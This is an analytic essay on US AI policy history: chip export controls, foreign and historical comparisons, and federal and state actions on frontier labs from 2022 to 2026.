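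### From Dutch machines to American chips

The chip controls are a useful comparison because the same president and White House staff who imposed them left frontier labs alone. The public was no more interested in AI when the controls were imposed, and both questions were about compute. The two cases differed in who would bear the burden of a rule and what its supporters had to prove.

Earlier attempts to keep advanced chips from China's military had mostly failed. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, shell companies kept buying the processors, and one of the centres later built world-leading supercomputers with them.

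The first Trump administration had more success controlling chipmaking machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, to sell one to a Chinese customer for $150 million. These machines print the very fine circuits on the fastest chips. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that US officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale. American rules covered a foreign product if US-made parts accounted for more than 25% of its value, but the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its US-made parts did not reach that threshold.

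The officials then tried persuasion. They held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House that July, he received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused at the end of June, and the Dutch did not renew it. Most of this became public only because people involved talked to reporters months later. Washington could evidently stop a sale by informal pressure, at least when a friendly government had the legal power that Washington lacked.

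The government developed a better legal tool after an earlier one failed. In 2019 the administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that this was "a humbling experience", because suppliers said that goods they shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the Commerce Department responded by expanding its foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made anywhere with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used American tools, so Commerce could now forbid it to make chips for Huawei.

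Analysts outside the administration were meanwhile working out why chips mattered for AI. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, Ben Buchanan complained that policymakers treated computing power as "a boring commodity". He thought computing power gave some nations leverage over others because so few companies could produce it. He later said on the Practical AI podcast that Taiwan made about 97% of the most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC, which relied on machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

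By 2021 Buchanan and several like-minded colleagues were working in the White House. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that they had been told to work on chip-making equipment since the presidential transition. They extended the plan to AI chips and added the foreign direct product rule. Tarun Chhabra, whom several officials call a key architect of the policy, brought in the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. President Biden told the team to keep the controls narrow and had approved them by early 2022.

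They then waited for months, mainly because Washington wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls and the talks were slow. But Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One former official said the crisis created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though they were not a response to it. That month the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

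In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, instead of staying a generation or two ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. The bureau required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China and told applicants to expect a refusal. According to CSIS, the rule covered chips that could both do at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This exchange speed mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips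 to work together. Game console chips are also fast, but they work alone, so China could still buy them.

The rule also restricted chip-making equipment and its components, to stop China from making its own replacements. It used the foreign direct product rule to prevent foreign factories from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. Americans needed a licence even to help make advanced chips in China.

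None of this limited what an American lab could train. OpenAI could use as many of the chips as Microsoft was willing to buy. American companies faced the ban only in China, where even American-owned data centres could no longer get the chips. Export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that person's country, but the Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to apply the new licence requirement for AI chips to such cases. A chip design company in California therefore had no new reason to take its Chinese engineers off their work.

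### Why officials could act on chips

The administration did not need Congress to pass a new law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allowed the Commerce Department to control exports. The act also exempted the department from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments only after the rule had begun to take effect. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

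Passing a new law was much harder, even one that gave companies money. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), senior White House staff spent a great deal of time finding the sixty Senate votes it needed. Republican leader Mitch McConnell and several colleagues supported the bill only after a late briefing that included former Trump officials. A bill that placed duties on technology companies would presumably have been even harder to pass.

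The chip rule was practical because few companies had to obey it. Nvidia made about 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate CSIS cites, and three companies led the market for chip-design software. The bureau expected only about 1,700 extra licence applications a year.

The administration also had a national-security case that did not depend on future advances in AI. The bureau's stated reasons include nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Officials wrote these reasons down before ChatGPT was released, which supports Buchanan's later account.

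Accounts differ on how much invoking China helped. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But a senior Biden official told the Carnegie Endowment that, apart from the CHIPS Act, the argument about competition with China "didn't tend to move people that much". Both may be right, since fear of China could easily help a policy aimed at China without persuading anyone to support unrelated laws.

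Companies objected, but mostly too late. The rule caught Nvidia by surprise, and executives flooded the White House with calls after it came out. The three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a well-connected lobbyist and had more success than Nvidia in keeping later rules narrow. The companies' experience counts against the simplest version of the interests explanation, in which companies can stop whatever they dislike. It also suggests why combining secrecy with existing authority was so useful, since Nvidia had little chance to fight a rule it had not seen.

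Technical knowledge was essential, though the team still made mistakes. Nvidia soon designed the A800, which exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the rule, and sold it in China until the Commerce Department banned it in 2023. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in hindsight he would have started with the 2023 measure, which is based on a chip's performance relative to its area. Officials with less expertise would probably have made larger errors. A former official compared the later loss of such staff to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

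CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the chip controls "a bold act of bureaucratic foresight" because officials had seen AI's importance before ChatGPT made it obvious. They deserve credit for that. But some people in the White House already understood in 2021 what drove AI progress, so the government can't excuse the lack of any duty on American labs by saying that nobody there understood it.

Frontier labs also met several of the conditions that made the chip rule possible. There were even fewer frontier labs than important chip companies. The Defense Production Act, which Biden's 2023 order relied on, might have supported a requirement to report large training runs. Export-control law was flexible enough for the government to use it on Anthropic's models in 2026.

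Officials already accepted the goal of keeping military technology from China, but not any goal that a reporting rule for labs would have served. There is no public sign that Buchanan's group proposed such a rule, and its members had come to the White House to work mainly on China.

### What the EU, China and Britain did before ChatGPT

If America's tradition of light regulation were the main reason for federal inaction, governments without that tradition should have acted sooner. All governments faced the same technology over the same years, and officials in Brussels or Beijing could read the GPT-3 paper as easily as officials in Washington. But their countries differed in both legal tradition and industry. Britain had DeepMind, China had several companies and institutes training large models, and the EU had no lab of comparable size.

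The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the EU's approach as horizontal, meaning that one law covers AI across the economy, with stricter duties for riskier systems. China's is vertical, with separate rules for particular technologies. Britain, like the United States, has been more cautious about regulating. These descriptions also fit the years before ChatGPT quite well.

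The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The draft would have banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and required testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. No American proposal at the time combined such a wide scope with such large penalties.

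The draft classified systems by their intended purpose, which made GPT-3 hard to classify. OpenAI had not built it for hiring or credit. A company that turned it into a hiring tool would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The draft's introductory text said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with such companies. OpenAI would have had to make sure that people knew when they were talking to a chatbot, but it would not have had to report a training run or seek permission for one.

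EU member states soon noticed the gap and disagreed about how to fill it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the Act merely because someone might use them for a risky purpose. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed giving developers of these systems some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments formally agreed on a compromise that left the Commission to work out the details of those duties.

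None of this was law yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with special duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times as much compute as GPT-3. European lawmakers added that threshold after ChatGPT. Congress had no comparable draft. European officials had begun theirs in good time, but the technology overtook it, which is a classic case of the pacing problem.

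The EU already had one binding law that applied to training. Its data-protection regulation, in effect since 2018, covers personal information that companies collect from the web, including to train models. In early 2022 Italy's data-protection authority used it to fine Clearview AI €20 million for building a facial-recognition system from scraped photographs. But European regulators do not appear to have used it against a large language model before ChatGPT, even though developers trained such models on huge amounts of web text.

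European data protection regulators began to act within months of ChatGPT's release. At the end of March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes, which included giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training. Neither the law nor the basic way of training these models had changed since GPT-3, so this is unusually good evidence for the attention explanation, at least where regulators already had the power to act.

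France also supported a large model directly. In 2022 an international group of researchers organised by the AI company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer. The government paid for the computing, but the researchers decided how to release the model and wrote a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses.

China went furthest in adopting binding rules. In March 2022 it began to enforce regulations on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in news, video and shopping apps. Companies had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies whose services could influence public opinion also had to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. That August the regulator published a first list of thirty registered algorithms, including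 ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The regulator then turned to synthetic media, publishing a draft in January 2022 and issuing the final regulations on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release. The regulations covered programs that write text or hold conversations as well as those that fake faces and voices. Providers had to verify users' identities and label content that might mislead people. Both providers and their technical suppliers had to manage training data properly. The regulations took effect in January 2023.

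A Chinese company planning a public chatbot in late 2022 therefore had to prepare for binding rules, while an American company faced nothing similar. The Chinese rules covered services offered to the public and what those services might spread, but they did not limit a model's size or require permission to train one. In 2021 Huawei announced a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, and a research institute backed by the Beijing government announced one with 1.75 trillion, though that model used only some of its parameters for any given word. China's government appears to have encouraged this work.

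Beijing moved quickly because the Cyberspace Administration already policed online content, and regulating programs that recommend or write content was an obvious addition to its job. As with the American chip controls, an existing agency used powers it already had for a purpose its government had long accepted, and it did not need to believe that AI would become extraordinarily powerful.

Britain is the closest match to the United States because it also had a leading AI lab and preferred light regulation. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, a much stronger statement than anything the White House had published. Three months later DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. In July 2022 the government proposed that existing regulators apply broad principles to AI, without a new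 law at first, so DeepMind had no new duty when it trained its next model.

In 2017 Britain's data-protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind records on 1.6 million patients to test a medical app. From January 2022 the British government could review and block purchases of companies in sensitive sectors, including parts of AI, on national-security grounds. That power might have mattered in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, but Britain did not have it then.

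By November 2022, none of these governments had limited the training of frontier models or required labs to report it. Doctrine cannot fully explain this, because Europe and China were willing to regulate AI, though they regulated its uses and content. In 2021, hardly any official anywhere seems to have thought of regulating training runs.

### Nuclear energy and genetic engineering

Comparisons with older technologies are less controlled, because the governments, the risks and the public mood were all different. The country and its constitution were the same, though, and experts thought both AI and the older technologies might be very dangerous before they could measure the danger. For Buchanan, who stresses that AI came from private companies, the most important difference is that Washington was paying for the earlier research.

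At first, physicists tried to control nuclear research themselves. German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, and within months the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American scientists set up a committee that screened papers before publication, with much more success. OpenAI later faced a similar problem with GPT-2.

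Federal funding for the atomic bomb started small. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and its first grant was $6,000 for an experiment at Columbia University. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had spent about $2 billion. Companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants, but under government contracts and military secrecy. The government did not have to be convinced that a bomb was worth $2 billion to make the first grant, whereas Sam Altman reportedly began by asking for billions.

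President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that produced it. It also made information about weapons and nuclear fuel secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if they were a scientist who had never worked for the government. Spies could face the death penalty. Private companies could not own a reactor until a 1954 law allowed it under licence.

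Government ownership made the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 much easier to write. The government already owned the plants, employed or paid the experts and knew what they were working on, so Congress did not have to take control of an industry from its investors. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. But the destruction of two cities would have given Congress a strong reason to act even if a private company had built the bomb, so we cannot tell from this case how much the funding mattered by itself.

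Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is a more helpful comparison because nothing had gone wrong before scientists called for limits. In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

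The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one like those used for the deadliest germs, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. An institution that ignored them could lose its grants. The guidelines were also easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended. The NIH began to relax them within about three years, once biologists had more evidence that the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

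The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, several of which would have extended federal rules to private laboratories. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance that covered everyone. Elsewhere, companies generally said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

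The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows the difference that federal money made. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use a natural human gene, for which the guidelines required the highest level of containment. In September 1978 the researchers flew to Porton Down, a British military research site with a suitable laboratory, but the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. A team from the new company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California had succeeded that summer. It used private money and built its gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules.

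Harvard's researchers went to a British military laboratory because of the NIH's conditions. Washington lacked that kind of influence over OpenAI, whose position was much closer to Genentech's. Congress failed to regulate Genentech even after a public controversy and well over a dozen hearings and bills. The recombinant DNA case is therefore less encouraging than people who want "an Asilomar for AI" sometimes suppose.

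### How the explanations fare

| Case | Who paid for the technology | Power officials already had | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | Mostly companies | Export-control law | A near-ban on sales of the best AI chips |
| EU, to November 2022 | Mostly companies | Data-protection law | Fines over scraped photographs, but no limit on training |
| China, to November 2022 | Companies and state-backed institutes | The internet regulator's powers | Rules for algorithms and synthetic content |
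| Britain, to November 2022 | Google, in DeepMind's case | Data-protection law and, from 2022, review of takeovers | No limit on training |
| US nuclear energy, 1946 | The federal government | Ownership and wartime secrecy | Government monopoly |
| US recombinant DNA, 1976 | Mostly federal grants | Conditions on grants | Safety rules for grant holders only |
| US frontier labs, to November 2022 | Donors and companies | Arguably the Defense Production Act | None |

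The most consistent condition for a binding rule was that the government already had power over the activity. Every binding rule in the table except the Atomic Energy Act came from an agency that already had the authority to issue it, and that Act mostly continued control the government already had through ownership. Where officials needed a new law to control private work, as with recombinant DNA companies or the EU's AI Act, they failed or took years. Federal agencies had no obvious authority over language models, which explains much of their inaction.

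These comparisons weaken the timing explanation. Officials knew little about the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1976, and Buchanan could not prove his theory of compute in 2021, but the government acted both times. Ignorance seems to matter less when a rule is easy to revise. The pacing problem does, however, describe what happened in Brussels.

Public attention explains Italy's sudden interest in ChatGPT and contributed to the Atomic Energy Act, but the White House prepared the chip controls while few people cared about AI. The lack of attention may even have helped, since a small group could work for over a year without much interference. The government could therefore regulate without much public interest, but the lack of it probably prevented new laws, which need the support of many more people.

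Government expertise seems necessary for rules as technical as the chip controls, but the White House had the right experts from 2021 and did not use them to regulate labs. A market-driven doctrine would explain why Washington made an exception for national security, and CSIS describes the chip controls as a break with decades of largely market-driven policy. This explanation is also consistent with Britain's caution, but it does little to explain why China and the EU did not regulate training.

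Attention to other AI issues explains the neglect of frontier AI better in Europe and China than in the United States. Europe and China wrote rules, or at least detailed drafts, on the subjects that dominated debate about AI, such as biometric surveillance, hiring and fake videos, but paid little attention to the training of general-purpose models. The United States had no binding federal rules even on most of the subjects that dominated debate.

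These judgments rest on seven cases, too few to separate the causes. In 1946 the government paid for nuclear research, owned the plants, had just fought a world war and had seen what the weapon could do. Any of these alone might have been enough to lead to strict control. The chip case presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because the existing authority, the national-security argument and the foreign target were all present at once.

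People compare AI with nuclear energy and recombinant DNA because governments famously controlled them, but other cases lead to different conclusions about funding and control. Government funding does not guarantee control. DARPA paid for the network that became the internet, yet the Clinton administration's 1997 framework left the internet largely to the private sector. Governments can also control privately funded technology, at least once people have died. Private companies developed most new medicines in the 1930s. In 1938, a few months after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

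All three foreign governments also had little influence on frontier training, so the differences between them cannot explain that result. A more useful comparison would be a country that had required labs to report large training runs in 2021, but no country had.

Buchanan tried to avoid analogies when he briefed officials. He told Practical AI that officials had to confront AI on its own terms rather than as another version of nuclear technology or the internet, although he admitted that he had called his own book on AI *The New Fire*. His caution is reasonable when predicting what AI will do, but comparisons are harder to avoid when explaining what a government did. The comparison with the chip controls is the most reliable because it involves the same officials in the same year.

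## How fast Washington moved after ChatGPT

The officials who wrote the chip controls were still in the White House when OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later. President Biden had two more years in office, and the Defense Production Act still gave him the same powers. That winter, the main change was that many more people were thinking about language models, so the following months are a fairly good test of the attention explanation. If attention was all that Washington lacked, binding rules on frontier labs should have followed soon after 30 November 2022. The table counts the days from that date.

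| Day | Date | Federal action | Legal duty on frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 4 May 2023 | White House meeting with the heads of four companies | None |
| 167 | 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman's Senate testimony | None |
| 233 | 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments from seven companies | None |
| 334 | 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on the largest training runs and on safety tests |
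| 782 | 20 January 2025 | Repeal of that order | None |
| 1,280 | 2 June 2026 | Order setting up pre-release reviews | None |
| 1,290 | 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Withdrawal of both models |
| 1,399 | 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | None |

### The first eleven months

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same day, the White House announced $140 million for new AI research institutes. Several companies also agreed to let hackers test their models at a conference that August, but the meeting created no new legal duties.

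Twelve days later Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He had proposed something similar on his blog in 2015, but now he ran a company that such an agency would regulate. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

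In July the White House obtained promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the models' parameters from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks with the government and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of the promises applied only to models more capable than GPT-4 and the others already available. There were no penalties for breaking them, and the companies intended them to last only until binding rules covered the same subjects.

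Executive Order 14110 went further. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but Biden also used the Defense Production Act to impose requirements directly on developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The Commerce Department began demanding these reports in January 2024.

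Within eleven months of ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration's order created a duty to report large training runs, the easy, reversible step that Washington had passed over since 2016. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run or delay a release. The president and his legal powers were the same before and after ChatGPT's release, so the adoption of this duty is the best evidence for the attention explanation.

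### How senators talked about AI

Congress also reacted quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The share of witnesses from companies rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10%.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied whether company witnesses influenced senators. Leach sorted into themes about 15 hours of testimony from the six AI oversight hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate subcommittee that questioned Altman. Senators often repeated three of the industry's ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

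The senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

The belief that AI was inevitable affected rules on training more directly. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal said he did not think it would happen, because companies were in a gold rush. Cory Booker of New Jersey said there was no way to put the genie in the bottle. A senator who believes this may still support audits or lawsuits, but has little reason to draft a limit on the size of models.

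Leach probably overstates the industry's dominance. He writes that the industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but also that 21 people testified. He classes Yoshua Bengio, a professor who had signed a call for a pause, as partly industry. Senators who said the same things as executives also did not necessarily learn them from the executives. Leach treats the companies' forecasts as hype, which is harder to defend now. OpenAI has since classed a model, Astra, at its "critical" level for hacking ability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

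Senators still proposed strict rules despite these ideas. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Blumenthal evidently thought licensing was possible, although a pause was not. The framework was only an outline for a law, and Congress never voted on such a law.

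### More bills, fewer laws

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 171 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024. An earlier edition counted 181 for 2023, so small differences mean little. Committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023 and 2024, 84% more than in the previous Congress. Yet only four AI bills passed in 2024, compared with nine in 2022, the second year of the previous Congress.

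The running totals suggest a similar fall. Stanford HAI had counted 22 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2022, and in its 2025 report it counted 27 from 2016 to 2024. If the two counts are comparable, Congress passed about five AI laws in the two years after ChatGPT's release, down from twelve in the two years before. The number of laws fell by more than half while the number of bills rose by about three quarters. These counts may overstate the fall, because Stanford HAI still counts a large defence act as a single law. The 2026 edition, which uses a different source, gives a total of only 25 laws up to 2025.

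Federal agencies were busier. Stanford HAI searched by keyword and found one AI-related regulation in 2016, 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the most in 2024. Other regulations covered employers' use of algorithmic scores, deception in election campaigns and chip exports. A Treasury rule uses training compute to decide which investments Americans may make, but it applies to investments in AI developers in China.

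Congress did pass one AI law with serious penalties, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, almost six years after the House hearing on deepfakes. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. It does not limit which models a lab can train.

### Repeal in Washington, new laws in the states

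President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require the order's reports every quarter, but never finished it. Trump could end the reporting requirement on his own because it rested on an executive order rather than a new law. His administration then concentrated on removing regulations and building data centres. In July 2025, however, Trump used the government's purchasing power by ordering agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of political neutrality.

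State legislatures, by contrast, kept passing AI laws. Stanford HAI counts one AI-related state law in 2016, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 in 2024 and 144 in 2025, so growth from 2024 to 2025 was 15% or 45%, depending on the method. The totals again include laws only loosely about AI, such as a Massachusetts act that sets aside $25 million of its $1.26 billion for AI.

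Democratic and Republican states have both regulated companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. California and New York, both run by Democrats, did so in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six more states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed similar laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

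California also regulated the frontier labs themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on safety testing, in September 2024, but exactly a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53. He signed it 1,034 days after ChatGPT's release. Developers of the largest models must now disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, the state's law has much more effect than an ordinary state law. New York has since passed its own law on frontier models.

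Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

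### Reviews and withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's hacking ability renewed the White House's interest in frontier AI. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

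Under this order, agencies had to design classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taking part was voluntary, and the order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order to the Biden requirement, although the Biden requirement was compulsory and covered training plans as well as finished models.

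Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had warned about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

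This is the first publicly known case in which a federal action clearly overrode a frontier lab's decision to release a model. The government needed no new law, because the 2018 act behind the chip controls already gave the Commerce Department its authority over exports.

The withdrawal also showed how little the government had prepared. Officials and companies had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was, and one person familiar with the events told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the controls. Biden's order had required companies to report test results on this kind of weakness. Those reports would have given officials some experience with the problem, though not necessarily a standard.

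OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare, which calls the result a licensing system in practice. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's later wide release of the model. OpenAI also let officials review Astra before release. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it". The White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what officials ask for or whether a lab has ever changed a model in response.

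On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

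The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still nonbinding and legally much like the promises Biden obtained in 2023, except that it has deadlines.

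### The bills in Congress

Congress had more detailed proposals by 2026 than when Altman first testified. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

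Much stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised without Obernolte, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
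- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models even before a company used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a lab's models improve or how much goes into developing them.

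The SAFE AI Act would be the first federal law to control the pace of frontier research, although most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. It is the only one of these bills with sponsors from both parties. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### Why attention did not lead to a law

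Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had held many more hearings and proposed many more bills, but had not passed a binding law on how companies develop models. This record fits the popular version of the attention theory poorly. It fits the more careful version much better, in which a new law needs attention, a finished proposal and a majority. In 2023 there was plenty of interest but only outlines of a licensing law. By the time Congress had detailed bills, the president opposed mandatory licensing.

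Divided government is part of the reason Congress passed no law on frontier models. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, while Democrats held the Senate and the White House. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. One party often controls a whole state government, which helps explain why the states passed so many laws. But many officials who could have approved strict rules did not want them. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House from January 2025 and still passed no such law, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's first bill after a Democratic legislature had passed it.

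The doctrine of light regulation explains this pattern fairly well. A government following it would rely on voluntary promises and impose binding rules mainly where national security powers already allowed them. Biden's reporting requirement was based on a defence law, and the Anthropic withdrawal was based on export controls. Trump's repeal and his voluntary reviews also fit the doctrine, but his administration's informal pressure on labs clearly does not.

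The evidence about companies' influence is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for licensing at a 2023 hearing and did not get it, which counts against the idea that Congress simply does what the labs want. But technology companies disagreed with one another, and IBM argued against Altman's approach at the same hearing. The reported calls before Trump delayed his order in May 2026 are better evidence for the interests explanation, because the order he later signed was narrower. However, PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump himself worried such a policy could weaken America's technological edge.

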